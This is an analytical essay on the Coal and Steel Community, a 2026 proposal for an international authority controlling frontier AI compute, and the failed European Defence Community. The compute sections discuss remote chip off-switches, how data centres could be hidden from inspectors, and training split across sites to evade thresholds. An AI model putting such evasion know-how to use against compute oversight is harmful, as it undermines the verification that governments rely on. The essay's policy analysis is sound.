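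The main dispute was over whether the limits should be compulsory. *Considérations formulées par le représentant allemand* (ECSC High Authority, 1959) records that a week earlier the German government had offered to accept the High Authority's quantities as a basis. But it wanted mining companies to promise to respect the limits, using methods they chose themselves. Germany argued that quotas would hold back efficient mines and that only Belgium needed special measures. The French feared that restricting their own mines to help Belgium's would amount to "exporting unemployment into France". Italy wanted to go on buying cheap American coal.

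The Council voted on 14 May. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands supported the plan, and France, Italy and West Germany opposed it. According to Laybourn's report for *Le Monde*, *France, Germany and Italy categorically reject High Authority plan* (1959), the plan would have passed if either France or West Germany had supported it. Italy's support alone would not have been enough, because the four votes in favour would not have included a large producer. Jean-Marcel Jeanneney, the French minister chairing the meeting, said the Council considered the plan too *dirigiste*, or centrally directed.

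Belgium had threatened to cut its coal market off from the rest of the Community if the Council did nothing. That evening the ministers agreed to raise aid for Belgium's partly unemployed miners from $2 million to $5 million and to let the Belgian government subsidise coal. From January 1960 the High Authority, which had been created to unite the Community's coal market, itself restricted the coal trade between Belgium and the other members.

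The High Authority could still act alone where the treaty allowed it to, so Alter and Steinberg go a little too far in calling the vote in some ways the Community's "death knell". When governments could not agree on steel tariffs in 1963, the High Authority used its own powers to recommend a minimum of 9%, which was binding as an aim, although the French government objected (CVCE, *The ECSC in difficulties*, 1997). But it could not control output when both large producers were opposed.

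### Steel quotas in 1980

In 1967 the European Commission, the executive of what is now the European Union, took over the High Authority's powers. By 1980 steelworks in the nine member states could make far more steel than they could sell. Companies had limited their sales voluntarily since 1977, but some German and Italian firms refused to accept tighter limits in 1980, and prices fell by more than 30% that year. In early October the Commission asked the Council to approve compulsory quotas.

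West Germany alone opposed them. Norman Tebbit, a British minister, told Parliament that the Council needed three meetings to reach unanimous agreement on 30 October (Hansard, 1981). The treaty required only a majority for the Council's assent, but the other eight governments kept bargaining until West Germany agreed.

Germany won substantial concessions in return, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West German steel industry bows to limits on production*. The Council dropped minimum prices and import controls, limited the quotas to nine months and changed the base year, which raised Germany's share of the market from 30.1% to 32.25%. It also doubled the production threshold below which companies were exempt, to 6,000 tonnes a quarter, which exempted 62 of Germany's 75 steel companies instead of 22. After Chancellor Helmut Schmidt telephoned British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher,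 the Council exempted small tubes too.

The Commission set each remaining company's quota by cutting its output from earlier years by a fixed percentage. Inspectors checked the companies' figures. Hansard (1980) puts the planned cut in crude steel output for the last quarter of 1980 at 14.2% from a year earlier. The Christian Science Monitor reported 18%, possibly from a different starting point.

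The quotas lasted almost eight years instead of nine months, ending on 30 June 1988. The British government complained that they had prevented British steelmakers from exploiting their competitive position (Hansard, 1988). According to a later volume of Hansard (1988), the nine countries' steelmaking capacity fell by 21%, from about 203 million tonnes in 1979 to a forecast 161 million in 1987. West Germany cut its capacity by almost a third and accounted for about half of the total reduction, while Italy cut only 4%.

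Those figures give some support to the German complaint that efficient producers would pay for inefficient ones. But companies closed plants for many reasons, and from 1981 the Commission also made its approval of national subsidies depend on closures. Overcapacity remained when the quotas ended, and the Commission estimated it at 30 million tonnes, according to another Hansard (1988) report. More than 152,000 people had lost their jobs in the restructuring, according to European Sources Online.

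Legal power over an industry was of limited use until enough governments wanted the Community to use it. In 1980 the Commission used a treaty article that the High Authority had tried and failed to use in 1959, when three governments thought they could manage better alone. By 1980 the slump had hurt producers in every large member state, and their voluntary limits had already collapsed. Germany also had less reason to hold out once it had won exemptions for most of its companies.

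### Trade and cartels

The Community had less effect on trade than its founders hoped. When its common market opened in February 1953, the members abolished tariffs and quotas that no longer existed in practice, as Alter and Steinberg point out. The real barriers were less visible, and many of them survived. Railways charged lower rates to local producers, the French government controlled steel prices, and several governments gave their companies cheap loans or tax credits.

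Companies had to publish their prices and keep to them. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most did not, and began to let them deviate from their published prices by up to 2.5%. France and Italy challenged this, and the Court ruled it illegal. Alter and Steinberg call the Community "mainly a paper tiger" and note the irony that only the High Authority was really held to the rules.

Ernst Haas, a political scientist who studied the Community's early years, was more impressed, reporting in 1958 that national steel markets were becoming more connected and that companies and unions were organising across borders. Production figures cannot settle the disagreement, because although steel output rose from 92 million tonnes in 1962 to 156 million in 1974, according to European Sources Online, Japan's output roughly quadrupled over the same period without a coal and steel community.

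The record on cartels is also poor. According to CVCE (1997), the Community missed its targets for dismantling them and never completely dissolved the Ruhr's coal-selling cartel, which France had especially wanted to break up. Still, France got its coke, and the German cartels did much less harm than France had feared. This was partly luck, because American coking coal became cheap and plentiful in the 1950s, which left German sellers with little power over French steelworks.

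In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), the historian Alan Milward offered an explanation for why governments created such an institution and then evaded its rules. He argued that after depression, war and occupation, governments had to win back their citizens' loyalty with jobs, growth and welfare. They gave powers to common institutions where this served those national aims, and their states came out stronger. Italy fits his argument well. It used public investment, tariffs and subsidies, some of them under exceptions to the Community's rules, to raise its steel production from 3 million tonnes in 1951 to more than 9 million in 1961.

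Milward's argument also fits the vote of 1959, when ministers judged the plan mainly by its effect on their own industries. It does not explain as well why governments that cared only about their recovery would accept a court and an executive able to rule against them, instead of signing a contract for coal. They probably did so because France did not trust a stronger Germany to honour a contract, and Germany would not accept controls that applied to it alone.

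### Whether the Community kept the peace

Schuman was wrong to say that the Community would make war materially impossible. Companies still owned their steelworks and governments still controlled their police, so a government determined to fight could have seized the plants on its territory. Its neighbours might have had some warning, since the High Authority could demand production figures and advance notice of investments. But in 1951 West Germany could not have attacked France even without the Community, because it had no army and American, British and French troops were stationed there.

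Josef Joffe argued in *Europe's American Pacifier* (1984) that American protection made cooperation among Western European states possible by removing their old reasons to fear one another. The order of events supports him, because the six signed their treaty two years after NATO was founded. Britain and Norway, which belonged to NATO but stayed out of the Community, have also been at peace with Germany.

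But an alliance with the United States does not guarantee peace between its members. Greece and Turkey both joined NATO in 1952 and came close to war over Cyprus in 1974. The Community's contribution was probably narrower than Schuman promised. It gave France and Germany a settlement of the Ruhr question that both could accept, whereas American troops could only have kept them from fighting about it.

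### The conditions that made it possible

American protection was probably indispensable to the agreement of 1951. Several other conditions helped, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment should check how many of them still hold:

1. The six had a powerful protector, the United States, which wanted them to unite, and a common adversary in the Soviet Union.
2. The existing controls on the Ruhr were about to end, so France could not keep things as they were by refusing to negotiate.
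3. Each government could expect a benefit at home. France wanted coal, West Germany wanted equal status, and the weaker industries received money and time to adjust.
4. West Germany, the country that the others most wanted to restrain, did not yet have full control of its own industry and gained freedom by joining.
5. Both parties to the central rivalry took part. Britain could stay out without defeating the purpose, because the treaty was meant to settle a problem between France and Germany.
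6. Inspectors could count coal and steel, and companies could not easily move a mine or a steelworks abroad.
7. Steelmaking technology changed slowly, and a small lead in it would not have let one member overpower the rest.
8. The treaty covered two industries and defined the High Authority's powers over them in detail, so governments knew roughly what they were giving up.

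## A plan for an international authority over computing power, modelled on the Coal and Steel Community

In 2026 a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a website that hosts many discussions of risks from AI, proposed the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, under which an international authority would control most of the computing power used for frontier AI. At first the authority's executive would resemble the High Authority of the Coal and Steel Community. The plan is a draft open for comments, and its author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

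### MAGIC, an earlier proposal

The plan builds on an older idea for a single world laboratory. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a secure research centre that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above roughly 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and order cloud computing companies to enforce the ban. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI had already used about 20 times that amount to train GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. *Taking control*, a 2023 companion paper, argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let them do this without getting into a race.

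Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to their proposal. The 2026 plan keeps the monopoly on frontier development and adds rules that let member states restrain the monopolist, as well as a strategy for pressing reluctant countries to join.

### How the authority would work

The central body would be the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (the compute authority). It would track each advanced chip from the factory to an approved data centre and keep count of the chips at each site. This looks feasible for new chips because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study of how to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. They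 conclude that inspectors could track new chips and, if tracking failed, halt production.

The authority would gather most frontier compute in a few places, beginning with the largest existing training centres and perhaps merging them. AI research using more than a set amount of compute could take place only there. As better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed for dangerous work, the authority would lower the limit, widening its monopoly. It would monitor everything that passed between the AI systems and the outside world and share the technology they produced among the members.

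Researchers are already working on tools for this kind of monitoring. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which inspectors record a timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner must later show that the work it declared would have produced the same traffic. The method works only at sites that inspectors know about.

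Member states would appoint the authority's leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The authority itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as developing safer systems and strengthening defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. A member that broke the rules would first lose access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models and, for the most serious offences, to some of its ordinary compute. Heavier penalties would need more votes.

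Members would gradually regain control of more compute, which they could use to run the authority's models for approved purposes. Quotas based on population and need would divide this compute among them, and would change over time. The United States has most of the world's AI compute but only about 4% of its people, so its loss could be very large.

A sufficiently large minority of members could also vote to pause AI development even if the executive wanted to continue. The author compares this to the Council of Ministers' power to restrain the High Authority. The resemblance is loose, because the mines went on producing as before when the ministers rejected the coal quotas of 1959, whereas a pause would interrupt work already under way.

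The second way is a set of remote off-switches on the chips, which about 30% of the members (the author's illustrative figure) could trigger together. In one possible design, the chips run only while they hold a digital licence that must be renewed regularly. With 20 members, each renewal could require 15 signatures, so any six members could stop the chips by refusing to sign. This would work even if the host country seized the building, unless its engineers altered the chips. If they did, states with the military means could still destroy the site, which is one reason the author wants to build in remote areas.

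### An example with 20 members

Suppose the authority has 20 members, including the United States and China, with one vote each, and applies the 30% threshold to pauses as well as off-switches. The plan doesn't set thresholds for penalties, so the first three thresholds in this table are invented.

| Action | Votes needed | Refusals needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Deny a member the most advanced models | 8 | 13 |
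| Deny it all advanced models | 11 | 10 |
| Cut its ordinary compute | 14 | 7 |
| Pause frontier development | 6 | 15 |
| Switch off a data centre | 6 | 15 |
| Attack a data centre as a last resort | One state with the means | No vote could prevent it |

If the United States, China and 12 other members wanted to train a much stronger model and the remaining six thought it unsafe, the six would lose by 14 to 6 under majority voting. Under this plan, they could stop the training run. The two superpowers could not protect the project by making a deal with each other, because they would need the support of at least 13 other members. This is an improvement on the UN Security Council, where either of them could veto action against its own project.

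But the six could also refuse to lift a pause until the others paid them or gave them larger quotas. If they were allies of a country with a secret data centre, they could pause everyone else's work while that country continued. The low threshold also undermines the penalties, because cutting a rival's ordinary compute takes 14 votes, but six are enough to switch off the data centre that supplies the rival. That would also cut off every other member that relies on the same site.

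The author thinks a 30% threshold is high enough to prevent abuse by a handful of states, but accepts that members might choose one above 50%. With 20 members, those thresholds require at least six and 11 votes, and a rough calculation illustrates the trade-off between them. If a model is dangerous and each member has an independent 50% chance of voting to stop it, at least six will do so about 98% of the time, but at least 11 will do so only 41% of the time. If the model is safe and each member has an independent 20% chance of wanting a shutdown for selfish reasons, at least six will want one about 20% of the time, and at least 11 less than 0.1% of the time.

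Governments vote in blocs, so the real odds would differ. A better rule might let six members impose a short pause that expired unless a majority renewed it. That would give the others time to examine the danger and would limit how much the six could extort.

### Why the author thinks inspections are not enough

The author expects an "IAEA for AI" to fail, partly because countries cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly ran a bioweapons programme that employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence had estimated roughly a tenth of that number until defectors revealed the programme's size. Detecting a violation may also achieve little. When Syria broke its commitments on chemical weapons, Russia vetoed action in the Security Council.

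A pause could also backfire by giving other countries and companies time to catch up with the leaders. More of them could then build dangerous systems, and those most willing to cheat would gain an advantage.

The author also argues that even if every state obeyed a limit on training, each would be under pressure to let AI run its factories, offices and armies, because people would be slower. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work, taxes or military service would have less reason to listen to them. An agency that only inspected training runs could do nothing about this.

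This last argument is the best reason for something stronger than inspection, but it also makes the plan enormous. To prevent a race to automate, the authority would have to supervise how its members used AI across their economies. The 1951 treaty covered two industries, and even in those the High Authority struggled to make companies keep to their published prices.

The argument from cheating is weaker, because a country that would hide a data centre from inspectors would also hide it from the compute authority. An inspection treaty could also be far stricter than the nuclear one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would place inspectors permanently at declared chip sites and require owners to power off any hardware whose use nobody could verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data centre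 inspections as possible today, but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring on their own. Moving the chips to fewer sites would reduce the labour. Governments could therefore get much of the oversight the author wants without creating a body that also builds the most powerful AI.

### Hidden data centres and smaller training runs

Any of these schemes could fail if it missed enough chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, drawing 10 megawatts, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in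 a 12-metre container. A country might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if it tried, though sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Ten thousand H100s are enough to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, the usual threshold for reporting. If each performed about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, the run would take about nine and a half months. The author estimates that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and that improvements made after training add roughly another threefold a year. From better training methods alone, the same cluster could match the result in about a month if it started two years later.

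The authority could respond by lowering its threshold, as both MAGIC and the 2026 plan propose, but inspectors would then have many more places to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

A developer can also divide one training run among several sites. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites average their changes, so they exchange far less data than chips in a single building normally do. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes runs that one organisation coordinates across distant sites from runs in which a community contributes computers without central control. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained by community projects had used about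 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. A government that secretly coordinated ten sites of 1,000 chips each would be a more serious problem for inspectors.

Some Europeans welcome the same techniques. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes distributed training as a way for Europe to build frontier models. No single European site can supply enough power to train one, nor will any soon (AMC Insights, 2026), but the need to put all the chips in one place is weakening. If Europe took this advice, it would be spreading out its own frontier compute while asking the rest of the world to concentrate theirs.

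Belfield concedes that large advances in algorithms or distributed training would greatly weaken the case for his own inspection agency. The 2026 plan argues that the compute authority could cope better with such advances. The authority would have far more compute and better AI than any cheat, so a hidden project would start well behind and might never catch up. The plan argues that controlling most of the world's compute would be enough, and that governments should start now, while the chip industry is still concentrated.

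That reply works better against some dangers than others. A hidden project years behind the authority would be unlikely to overpower the other members. But a model that could help somebody make a devastating biological weapon would be dangerous however far ahead the authority was. The authority's best response would then be to use its lead to prepare vaccines and other defences.

### The proposed role of France, Britain and the EU

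The author does not expect the United States or China to start the process. France, Britain and the EU would prepare the plan and begin a coalition, perhaps with just the Benelux countries or Europe's largest economies. The coalition might then expand to Canada, Japan and South Korea and, ideally, to both superpowers. Even without the superpowers, its members could use their positions in the AI supply chain to bargain for safer models and for access to frontier models.

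The more controversial part of the plan is a policy of declared threats. France and Britain would first make their nuclear forces harder for an AI superpower to neutralise. European governments would then try to persuade others that building AGI outside a common framework endangers everyone. They would also announce that they might intervene against any country that went too far alone, including allies such as the United States, but would keep the exact thresholds vague. Their responses could escalate from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage, with military strikes on AI facilities as a last resort.

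This extends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. They suggest that states will sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner dominance, and that fear of sabotage could deter everyone from seeking it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, is sceptical. The 2026 plan also draws on Eric Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation*, which recommends using strategic pressure to remove obstacles to agreements that benefit everyone, rather than to extract concessions. The author therefore describes the announcements as warnings, and stresses that each step would leave the other side time to back down.

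The danger of escalation is still serious. If one nuclear power made a surprise attack on another's most valuable industry, the victim might take it for the start of a larger war. The author points out that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, but those two countries were already at war, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. Vague thresholds add to the risk, because a government could cross one without knowing it. Outsiders might also misjudge how advanced a project was and attack needlessly.

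The threat could fail or backfire even if nobody attacks. Many European countries depend on the United States for defence and on American companies for computing, so the American government might not believe the threat. If it did, the United States would have a reason to fortify its data centres or spread them out, and the author lists both measures among the things that would make an agreement harder to reach.

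The author doubts that France would act on this logic before AI was doing a substantial share of AI research, and worries that openly trying to sway public opinion abroad could backfire. The parts of the strategy most worth keeping are building the coalition and studying the plan, which European governments could do without making any threats.

### How the plan compares with 1951

The plan presents the speed with which the Coal and Steel Community was set up as encouraging. The six founding states signed the treaty eleven months after Schuman's announcement, and the institutions were at work by the summer of 1952. But those governments negotiated under conditions that the compute authority would mostly lack.

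No member of the Community was nearly as dominant in coal and steel as the United States is in AI. France and West Germany were the two largest producers, and each could defeat a plan for quotas with the help of smaller states. In the compute authority, the United States would bring most of the chips. If the authority began with the largest existing sites, many would be on American soil, guarded by American police and soldiers. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had planned to spread atomic plants around the world to guard against seizure. The compute authority would have to rely on its off-switches instead, or persuade the United States to let it move the chips. The MAGIC paper suggested Singapore as a neutral home for its laboratory. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) observes that the location of these data centers is becoming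 a strategic decision, so Washington would be unlikely to treat a move as a technical detail.

The six founding members of the Coal and Steel Community also had an outside protector, the United States, that wanted them to unite. No outside power could reassure the United States and China in the same way. The plan relies instead on members deterring each other, which is a much more dangerous source of security. A purely European coalition would be threatening the United States, its own protector.

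Coal and steel were easy to measure, and a tonne of steel in 1960 was worth roughly as much to an army as a tonne in 1951. Inspectors can count chips too, but what people can do with each chip changes quickly. The author estimates that the combined improvements in algorithms raise the useful output of a fixed set of chips about tenfold a year. If that continued for five years, a quota of 1,000 chips could do as much as 100 million chips could at the start. Members would have to renegotiate their quotas constantly, and each revision would affect the balance of power among them.

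The largest difference is what the leading state would gain. West Germany joined the Community to escape controls that applied to it alone, but the United States is under no such controls. Its biggest technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, equal to about 2% of the country's GDP. The plan calls for Washington to place most of that investment under an authority in which six small states could switch the clusters off.

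The author replies that the United States has more to lose by racing. Even if it won, it might lose control of its own AI systems, see a small group use them to seize power at home, or provoke a frightened nuclear rival into attacking. These risks are good reasons for the United States to want limits on everyone, including itself. But it could get much of the protection it needs from a verified agreement with China to stop at the same point, without giving anyone else control of its data centres.

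## The European Defence Community and the common defence that Europe has not built

The European Defence Community would have merged most of the armed forces of six countries, including West Germany, into one European army. France proposed it in 1950, the six governments signed the treaty in 1952, and the French National Assembly rejected it in 1954. No other treaty has come as close to giving a European union an army. The defeat of the Defence Community is relevant to AI because an authority in charge of very powerful systems would have to protect them from spies and hostile governments, and the EU still leaves most of that work to its member states.

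### The Pleven Plan

After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the United States feared a similar attack in Europe and pressed its allies to let West Germany rearm. The German occupation of France had ended only six years earlier. The French prime minister, René Pleven, needed a plan that would provide the German soldiers the Americans wanted without creating a German army. Jean Monnet modelled one on the coal and steel plan.

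Pleven presented his plan to the National Assembly on 24 October, in the *Statement by René Pleven on the establishment of a European army* (1950). He said his government had hoped that people would get used to a coal and steel community before anyone raised the subject of defence, but events had left it no choice. A European defence minister would run the army from a common budget, and national contingents would join it "at the level of the smallest possible unit". Countries that already had forces would keep control of those they did not contribute. West Germany had none, so all its soldiers would serve under European command, and it would have no divisions or defence ministry of its own.

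### What the six governments signed

Over the next year and a half, German negotiators removed most of the clauses that discriminated against their country, as the historian Mourlon-Druol recounts. The treaty that the six signed in Paris on 27 May 1952 therefore required much more of France than Pleven's plan had.

| | Pleven Plan, 1950 | Treaty, 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | One European defence minister | A Commissariat of nine, with no more than two from any country |
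| National units | As small as possible | Up to about 13,000 soldiers in peacetime, roughly a division |
| National armies | Countries that had them could keep part of them | None, apart from listed exceptions |
| West German defence ministry | Forbidden | Allowed |

Under the text in the US Senate's *Treaty Constituting the European Defense Community* (1952), all troops would wear a common uniform except those for overseas territories, United Nations missions and the guard of a head of state. A French division would normally serve beside German or Italian ones in an army corps with a mixed headquarters.

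The Commissariat closely resembled the High Authority. It would train and station the troops, run the military schools and buy the weapons. But the Council of ministers would have to agree unanimously on the organisation of the forces, the most senior appointments, the size of the budget and each country's share of it, so a single government could stop the army from growing.

The Community would not have had full control of its army in a war either. If Soviet troops had crossed into West Germany, the treaty would have counted this as an attack on all six members, but each government would have decided whether to mobilise. The Commissariat's main job was to provide the army, which NATO's Supreme Commander, an American general, would have led in the fighting.

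### Article 38 and the political community

A European army needed a political authority above it, and many people thought an assembly drawn mostly from national parliaments was too weak for that role. Under Article 38 of the treaty, the Assembly was to study how to replace itself with an elected body, which could form part of a later "Federal or confederal structure". In September 1952, without waiting for the treaty to take effect, the foreign ministers asked the members of the coal and steel Assembly, with a few additions, to write a constitution within six months.

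The Ad Hoc Assembly's *Draft Treaty embodying the Statute of the European Community* (1953) proposed what historians call the European Political Community. Citizens would elect a Peoples' Chamber of 268 deputies, and national parliaments would choose a Senate of 87. The Senate would elect the head of a European government, who would pick the other ministers. Either chamber could bring the government down. The Community would be "indissoluble" and would form a single legal entity with the coal and steel and defence communities.

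The draft treaty for a Political Community came close to creating a federation, although it kept a council of national ministers and required courts to read the Community's powers narrowly. The six governments never signed it. Once the defence treaty failed, the Political Community had no army to supervise, and the governments dropped the plan.

### The vote of 30 August 1954

West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg ratified the defence treaty in 1953 and 1954. Italy waited for France, where successive governments put off the vote because they expected to lose. Pierre Mendès France, who became prime minister in June 1954, had doubts about the treaty himself. That August he asked the other five countries to make it less supranational, but they refused to go as far as he wanted.

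Mendès France then put the treaty to the National Assembly without making it a vote of confidence in his government. Édouard Herriot, a former prime minister, told the deputies that the treaty "would be the end of France". The deputies never voted on the treaty itself. They voted 319 to 264 for a procedural motion that ended the debate, while Mendès France and his cabinet abstained, according to TIME's *The Assassination*.

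### Why France rejected its own plan

The motion would have failed if 28 deputies had changed sides. With a margin that small, several causes may each have been enough to decide the vote, and historians have suggested at least half a dozen.

Fear of German rearmament is the most obvious explanation for the French Assembly's rejection of the defence treaty. Memories of the occupation were fresh, and opponents expected Germany to dominate the Community. But a few months later the same Assembly approved plans to admit a rearmed West Germany to NATO with a national army, which should have frightened it more. Days earlier, TIME reported, it had rejected German admission to the accompanying European defence pact by 280 votes to 259. TIME's *Reluctant Yes* called the majority "thin and feeble" and reported that every party except the Communists split.

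The December decision suggests that the loss of French sovereignty weighed heavily in the August vote, because under the new plans France kept its own army. The comparison is imperfect, because by December the deputies had seen how badly their allies took the August vote and had good reason to think that West Germany would rearm whatever they did.

Britain's absence also mattered. Opponents complained that the treaty would bind France to Germany while Britain, the obvious counterweight, stayed outside. Winston Churchill had mocked the proposed army as a "sludgy amalgam", according to ALCIDE's *The European Defense Community*, and his government offered only a loose association. The plans that the Assembly accepted in December made Britain a full member of the European pact and included a British promise to keep troops on the continent. Since the terms for French sovereignty changed at the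 same time as Britain's role, it is impossible to tell from the votes how much each mattered.

The war in Indochina probably mattered less directly, because France had lost the battle of Dien Bien Phu in May 1954 and agreed to an armistice in July, before the Assembly voted. But the defeat had left the French army weak, and the nationalist right feared weakening it further. France also still had an empire to hold, and under Article 13 of the treaty it would have needed the consent of NATO's Supreme Commander to take troops back from the European army for an emergency overseas.

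Stalin's death in March 1953 and the Korean armistice that July made a Soviet invasion seem less likely. *The refusal to ratify the EDC Treaty* (Deschamps, 1997) adds that American pressure for ratification irritated French deputies. Neither fully explains France's rejection on its own, since the four countries that ratified the treaty experienced the same easing of tensions and were also allied with the United States.

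Dwan (1996), in *An Uncommon Community*, draws on French, American and British archives to argue that French policy was more consistent than it looks. She concludes that officials both launched and abandoned the plan in pursuit of a leading position in the Western alliance. Changes to the plan fit this explanation. Under the 1950 version, France would have kept its own army while Germany had none. By 1954, France was about to become one of six equal members, while Britain and the United States remained independent powers.

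### NATO took its place

The allies found a substitute in less than two months. In October 1954 they agreed to admit West Germany to NATO, end the occupation and turn a 1948 defence pact into the Western European Union, which included Britain, West Germany and Italy. Every country involved had ratified these agreements by May 1955.

The Western European Union was an intergovernmental body that had no army and left military matters to NATO. It checked that West Germany kept its promise not to make atomic, biological or chemical weapons. Its members dissolved it in 2011. Deschamps calls it a "feeble substitute" for the Defence Community. Mourlon-Druol points out that West Germany gained more from the French refusal than it would have from the treaty, because it regained its sovereignty and got an army of its own.

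After that, governments had little reason to build a federal army. The United States had the German soldiers it wanted, and an American commander and American troops reassured the French about them. American protection had helped the coal and steel treaty, but it worked against the Defence Community by giving the French another way to accept a German army. Although NATO could not have shared out the Ruhr's coal, it could organise the defence of Western Europe, and it required France to give up less sovereignty than the Defence Community would have.

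### European defence in late 2026

Under the mutual defence clause in the EU's main treaty, Article 42(7), if a member suffers armed aggression on its territory, the others must help "by all the means in their power". The 1952 treaty contained a similar promise but also provided for forces to carry it out. Under the EU treaty, each government chooses what to send. France invoked the clause after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015 and then negotiated contributions with its partners one at a time.

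EU decisions on foreign and defence policy normally require unanimity. From 2023 Hungary blocked billions of euros meant to reimburse member states for arms sent to Ukraine. The treaty allows the Union to move to a full common defence only if all national leaders agree and every country then ratifies the decision.

Smaller groups of EU countries can cooperate more closely on defence under permanent structured cooperation, which began in 2017. Members make binding commitments, such as raising defence spending, and join whichever projects interest them, from cyber response teams to military transport. Every EU country except Malta takes part, so it is hardly the vanguard that the treaty's drafters intended. Each country also keeps its own troops and weapons.

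The EU has moved faster on joint defence funding than on joint military command. In May 2025 it adopted Security Action for Europe (SAFE), a €150 billion fund for defence loans. The Commission borrows on the markets and lends to governments, mainly so that they can buy weapons together. France received its first payment, €2.3 billion of a planned €15 billion, on 4 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU injects €2.3b into France’s defence as first step in €15b plan*, 2026). SAFE is part of a wider plan for €800 billion of investment, most of which would come from national budgets under looser EU borrowing rules.

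Some governments asked for less than the Commission had expected, which left €21.3 billion for a second round (The Brussels Times, *EU’s €21.3b SAFE loans seek defence upgrades, co-operation with Ukraine*, 2026). By early December nine countries had applied for about €12.1 billion of it. They want to spend around three quarters of that on their own forces and the rest on cooperation with Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *Nine nations seek record defence funding in EU’s Security Action plan*, 2026). A country can buy equipment for its own forces jointly with others, so these figures don't show how much of the buying will be joint.

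EU countries buy little of their defence equipment together. In the early 2020s the joint share was only about 18%, and in 2024 the Commission proposed a target of 40% by 2030. SAFE may help, but its rules let governments spend the loans on purely national projects in the first year. France and Germany have also scrapped their plan for a joint combat aircraft. In Verfassungsblog's *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (2026), the lawyers Federico Fabbrini, Niels Kirst and Franz Mayer cite the SAFE exception and the cancelled aircraft as signs that Europe is rearming country by country. They warn that by the end of the decade Germany alone may have a larger army than France and Britain combined.

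### Could France and Italy still ratify the treaty?

Fabbrini and his colleagues in ALCIDE, a project of lawyers, historians and economists, want to revive the 1952 treaty. They argue that it could still enter into force if France and Italy ratified it, because the other four signatories already have (ALCIDE 2025). This would require the approval of two parliaments, whereas changing the EU treaties requires the agreement of all 27 members. Members of both houses of the Italian parliament have introduced bills to ratify the 1952 treaty.

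Robert Schütze, another EU lawyer, calls this a legal fantasy in Verfassungsblog's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (2026). Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later treaty ends an earlier one on the same subject if the parties meant it to. Schütze argues that the 1954 agreements ended the 1952 treaty in this way. The Allies had made the end of West Germany's occupation depend on the Defence Community, and when it failed they rewrote that agreement around the Western European Union. The 1952 treaty was also meant to last only 50 years, so it would have expired around 2004.

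Its supporters reply that the Western European Union only revised the 1948 pact and did not replace the Defence Community. They add that governments can abandon a treaty openly, as they did in 2007 with the proposed EU constitution. Schütze seems to have the stronger argument, because all six governments turned to the new agreements in 1954 and have organised their defence without the old treaty ever since.

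Even if Schütze is wrong about the law, two more ratifications would not be enough in practice, because a common army could hardly work if Germany no longer consented to the treaty it ratified in the 1950s. Schütze notes that Germany has repealed the constitutional clause that supported the treaty and that its Constitutional Court would now require it to withdraw. The treaty's supporters accept that any of the four states that ratified could try to leave by citing changed circumstances.

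The treaty would also leave out Poland, Finland and the Baltic states at first, even though they border Russia. They were not among the six signatories and could join only by unanimous vote. In wartime, the treaty would still place the European army under NATO's Supreme Commander, which is awkward for Europeans who want such an army because they no longer trust the United States. Fabbrini and his colleagues suggest appointing a French general to that post.

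### The security powers an AI authority would need

Article 107 of the 1952 treaty was much like the licensing systems that some writers propose for frontier AI, except that it covered weapons research rather than AI training runs. It banned the production, import and export of military equipment, and research on it, without a licence from the Commissariat. The Commissariat could send inspectors into companies, and the Court could fine offenders up to 50 times the value of illegal products. Six governments signed the treaty, though the strictest rules applied to "strategically exposed areas", which in practice meant West Germany.

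A licence would not stop anyone from stealing a model by copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. An authority that held frontier models, or let companies in its territory build them, would need to keep the weights secret, guard the data centres, learn what rivals were doing and be able to respond to threats.

| Task | What the EU can do itself | What stays with its members |
|---|---|---|
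| Protect model weights | Require companies to secure their models | Counter-espionage and security checks on staff |
| Protect data centres | Set cybersecurity rules for operators | Police, air defence and troops |
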